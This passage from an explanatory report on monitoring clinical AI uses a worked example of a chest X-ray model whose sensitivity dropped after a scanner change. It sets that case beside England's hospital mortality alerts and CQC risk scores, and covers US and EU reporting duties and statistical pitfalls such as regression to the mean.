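| Flags observed | 15 | 12 | 27 |

The expected figure splits the fall into two parts:

total change = (expected − usual) + (observed − expected)

−13 = −1.6 − 11.4

The patients' ages account for 1.6 of the 13 missing flags, and the other 11.4 may be due to the model. If only 15% of the patients had been over 65, perhaps because a nursing home had moved its patients to another clinic, the expected number of flags would have been 30. Age would then have explained ten of the missing flags, and the alert would probably have had a harmless cause.

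However, the part attributed to the model is only what remains after accounting for age. It also includes the effects of chance, which typically moves the count by about six flags, and of any other differences between patients. Radiologists have to read some scans to find out whether the model is missing disease.

A change in labelling can't explain the fall, because the model flags scans before anyone labels them, but such a change could distort the next check. The analyst therefore mixes 100 random unflagged scans from the clinic's past two weeks with 100 from a similar site, and the radiologists read them without knowing which site each scan came from. They find four missed cases among the clinic's scans and one among the other site's.

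The model's scores predicted about 0.9 misses among the clinic's 100 scans. If the scores were accurate, four or more misses would occur by chance only about once in 75 times, so the scores are too low. In the alert week, 16 of the 27 flags were correct. If 4% of the 373 unflagged scans showed disease, the model missed about 15 patients and its sensitivity was about 52%. Because the sample of 100 is small, the true sensitivity could be from about 30% to 73%, but even 73% is far below the usual 90%.

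Finally, an engineer adjusts the contrast of that week's images to match the old scanner and runs the model again. It now flags 38 scans, and radiologists confirm that most of the newly flagged scans show disease. The patients and the definition of disease are the same, so the new images caused the failure. If the adjustment had made no difference, the team would have had to consider whether the disease itself now looked different.

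The clinic stays paused, and radiologists re-read all 742 unflagged scans from the two weeks before the pause. This takes about 37 hours, but it is worth doing because about 32 of those patients have undetected disease.

*High Time for Pathology AI* advises that after a change such as a new scanner, a model should pass validation again before it returns to use. Radiologists label every scan from the clinic during the pause, which provides the data for this validation. In six weeks they will see about 192 patients with disease. If the corrected model flags 173 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of 85% to 94%. The lower end of that interval just meets the requirement of a hospital that will accept no less than 85%, provided the engineers didn't use the same scans to make the correction.

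### Legal duties in December 2026

The hospital may also have to report harm to the missed patients. In the United States, federal medical-device rules (21 CFR Part 803) give hospitals ten working days to report a death that a device may have contributed to, both to the manufacturer and to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. These periods start when staff learn of the problem, so the hospital should record the date of each finding.

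No general US rule requires hospitals to track a model's accuracy. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

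The EU AI Act is more demanding. The supplier of a high-risk system must monitor its performance throughout its life (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). Organisations that use the system must also monitor it, and if they believe it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the supplier (Article 26). For AI in medical devices, these duties start in August 2027 at the earliest, so in December 2026 a hospital in the EU still relies on the medical-device rules, which already require manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends using purchase contracts to divide the monitoring between supplier and hospital.

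People who want to report a problem may not know where to send it. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw. Rao and colleagues note that public incident databases each use their own criteria.

### What happened after 860 hospital mortality alerts

The closest long-running precedent is a system for monitoring hospital deaths in England. Since 2007, a team at Imperial College London has searched monthly records for unusually high death rates in 122 diagnoses and procedures. The records cover all of England's general acute hospital trusts, each of which runs one or more hospitals. In *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) count 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016.

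Each diagnosis or procedure at each trust has its own CUSUM chart, which compares deaths with the number expected from the patients' ages, illnesses and other characteristics. The team set the thresholds so that each chart had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, because it feared that frequent false alarms would make hospitals lose confidence in the system. It withheld 206 of the alerts. Its policy was to hold back repeat alerts within nine months and alerts with fewer than five expected deaths, and the second rule left the smallest services without letters.

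For the other 654 alerts, the trust's chief executive received a letter with the chart, the numbers of admissions, deaths and expected deaths, and the probability that the alert was due to chance. The letter also suggested possible explanations, including random variation, poor data and an unusual mix of patients. The letters went out a median of 15 weeks after the death rate crossed the threshold. At the X-ray clinic, that delay would mean about 190 extra missed patients.

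The regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), also received every alert. It pursued 154 of the 204 alerts sent to trusts from 2011 to 2013. Trusts usually responded by reviewing patients' notes, for a median of 24 patients per alert.

| What the trust found | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Care that could be improved | 51 | 33% |
| Care that could be improved, and coding errors | 55 | 36% |
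| Coding errors only | 22 | 14% |
| Unusual case mix | 3 | 2% |
| Nothing to improve | 17 | 11% |
| No review or no stated cause | 6 | 4% |

In total, trusts found care that needed improvement after 69% of the alerts, and after 25% they thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Half of the alerts involved coding errors, which is another reason to check the data early.

The 69% is weak evidence that the alerts identified bad care. The reviewers knew about the alert and were looking for problems, and nobody reviewed notes from trusts without one. Cecil and colleagues cite research that found avoidable deaths at every hospital it examined, so a review of 24 patients might find something to improve almost anywhere. The 25% is more informative, but still reflects the trusts' own opinion. Trusts with repeated alerts for the same condition were also less likely to report problems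 in care (52%, compared with 75% after a single alert). We would expect the opposite if repeated alerts point to lasting problems, but only 27 cases had them. The X-ray radiologists avoided the first two weaknesses by also reading scans from a second site, without knowing which site had the alert.

### Why deaths may have fallen anyway

Death rates fell after the 172 alerts that Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) studied in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. The risk of death, adjusted for patients' characteristics, had risen by 5% a month in the year before the alert. It then fell by 61% over nine months and reached the expected level within 18 months.

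The 61% fall in risk appears to be relative to a projection in which deaths kept rising by 5% a month. The simple averages show a smaller fall of 40%, from 1.9 times the expected number of deaths in the three months up to the alert to 1.14 times ten to twelve months later.

Much of this fall could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose nothing is wrong at the X-ray clinic and the model flags 40 scans a week on average. By chance, the count occasionally falls to 28 or fewer and triggers an alert. Those weeks average about 26.5 flags and the weeks after them average 40, an increase of about half, even though nobody has done anything. A manager who sent a stern email after the alert might think the email caused the increase.

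Death rates behave the same way. A chart is most likely to cross its threshold after a run of bad luck, which also makes deaths appear to climb beforehand. The timing fits this explanation, since deaths fell from 1.9 to 1.3 times the expected number in the first three months after the crossing, before most of the letters had arrived. Cecil and colleagues point out that some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves and acted early, but the data can't separate the two explanations.

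With a chart for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures at each of 135 trusts, and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the team expected about 16.5 false alarms a year, or about 49 over the study period. That is roughly 19% of the period's 255 alerts, but the true share could be higher because the calculation assumes that all trusts have the same underlying death rate. A trust whose rate is always slightly above average can cross the threshold with less bad luck. Regression to the mean also affects real problems, because they too are more likely to trigger an alert in an unlucky month. The study also left out repeat alerts, which are more likely to come from problems that don't go away.

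To check whether its response to an alert worked, a hospital should therefore measure the result on new data and compare it with the usual level, not with the week that triggered the alert. The clinic does this with the six weeks of fully labelled scans.

### Whether risk scores predicted inspection results

The CQC also used statistics to decide which hospitals to inspect. It combined about 150 indicators, from death rates to staff flu vaccinations, into a single risk score for each trust. In *Intelligent Monitoring?*, Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016) compared these scores with the results of 103 later inspections by large teams of experts.

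| Risk score | Performing well | Performing poorly | Share performing poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low | 10 | 43 | 81% |

Inspectors found poor performance slightly more often at trusts with low scores. The scores were right for only 47.6% of inspections, whereas assuming that every trust was performing poorly would have been right for 80%. The scores were a little better at identifying the worst trusts. In the highest of six risk bands, 22% of trusts received the lowest rating, compared with 9% of the others. But that difference could be due to chance, and the highest band contained only six of the 13 worst trusts.

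A single total might hide useful indicators, so Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, analysed the indicators separately. They fitted a model to the first half of the trusts inspected and used it to predict the ratings of the rest. It got 24% right, about what guessing would achieve. The model had to estimate the effects of 57 indicators from about 60 trusts, so it fitted those trusts perfectly but learned almost nothing that applied to the rest. The indicators may therefore contain more information than the result suggests.

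Poor predictions don't prove the statistics were at fault, since inspectors can be inconsistent or may assess different things. But a score for a whole trust has a weakness, because it averages good and bad departments. Allen and colleagues recommend breaking the data down by site and specialty. A mortality alert already does this, and the trust can see from the alert letter which patients' notes to open.

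Griffiths and colleagues conclude that choosing which trusts to inspect offers little benefit because so many perform poorly. They suggest that the regulator might do better to inspect them all in turn or at random.

### Learning from closed alerts and quiet periods

A team can improve its thresholds only if it records how each investigation ended. Faust and colleagues sort errors into technical faults, data shifts with a known cause, data shifts with no known cause, and performance losses. Without a category for unexplained shifts, a busy investigator might record them as false alarms, which would make the monitor seem less precise than it is.

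The baseline is usually the first thing to correct. The hospital should remove the two faulty weeks from the clinic's history so that they don't lower the expected number of flags, then calculate a new baseline once the corrected model is running. If several false alarms came in weeks with public holidays, the team should change the expected count for those weeks instead of raising the limit for the whole year.

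Changing the limits themselves requires more data. The hospital's alert precision of 27% comes from only 26 investigations, so its 95% interval runs from 14% to 46%. This estimate is too uncertain to justify adjusting 48 separate charts. A yearly review that pools similar charts would be more reliable.

Records of alerts are also biased, because investigating alerts can identify false alarms but not faults that never triggered an alert. A team that learns only from its alerts will see many reasons to raise the limits and few to lower them. Cecil and colleagues acknowledge that their strict threshold made the mortality system less sensitive, and that a trust that received no letter may still have problems.

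The hospital therefore needs to investigate some groups even when nothing seems wrong. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses AI models that grade the output of clinical AI. It explains that rescoring stored test cases can show that a grader has changed, but only clinicians' review of new cases can show whether the grader is still reliable for current patients.

The X-ray network's weekly audit already samples scans at random, but only about ten of them come from the clinic. Every two months, the hospital could also randomly choose one of its 12 groups, excluding any with an alert, and investigate it as if it had one, including reading 100 unflagged scans. Six such checks would take about 60 of the 260 hours available each year, so the hospital would have to give up six other investigations.

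These checks can find only serious faults. If a group's sensitivity had fallen to 80%, radiologists would find about two misses in 100 scans instead of one, which could easily be chance. Finding no faults in six checks would also be only weakly reassuring, since up to 39% of groups without alerts could still have one. Finding a single fault would be much more informative, because the team could work out why no alert had come and either lower a limit that was too high or start tracking a statistic that would have revealed the fault.
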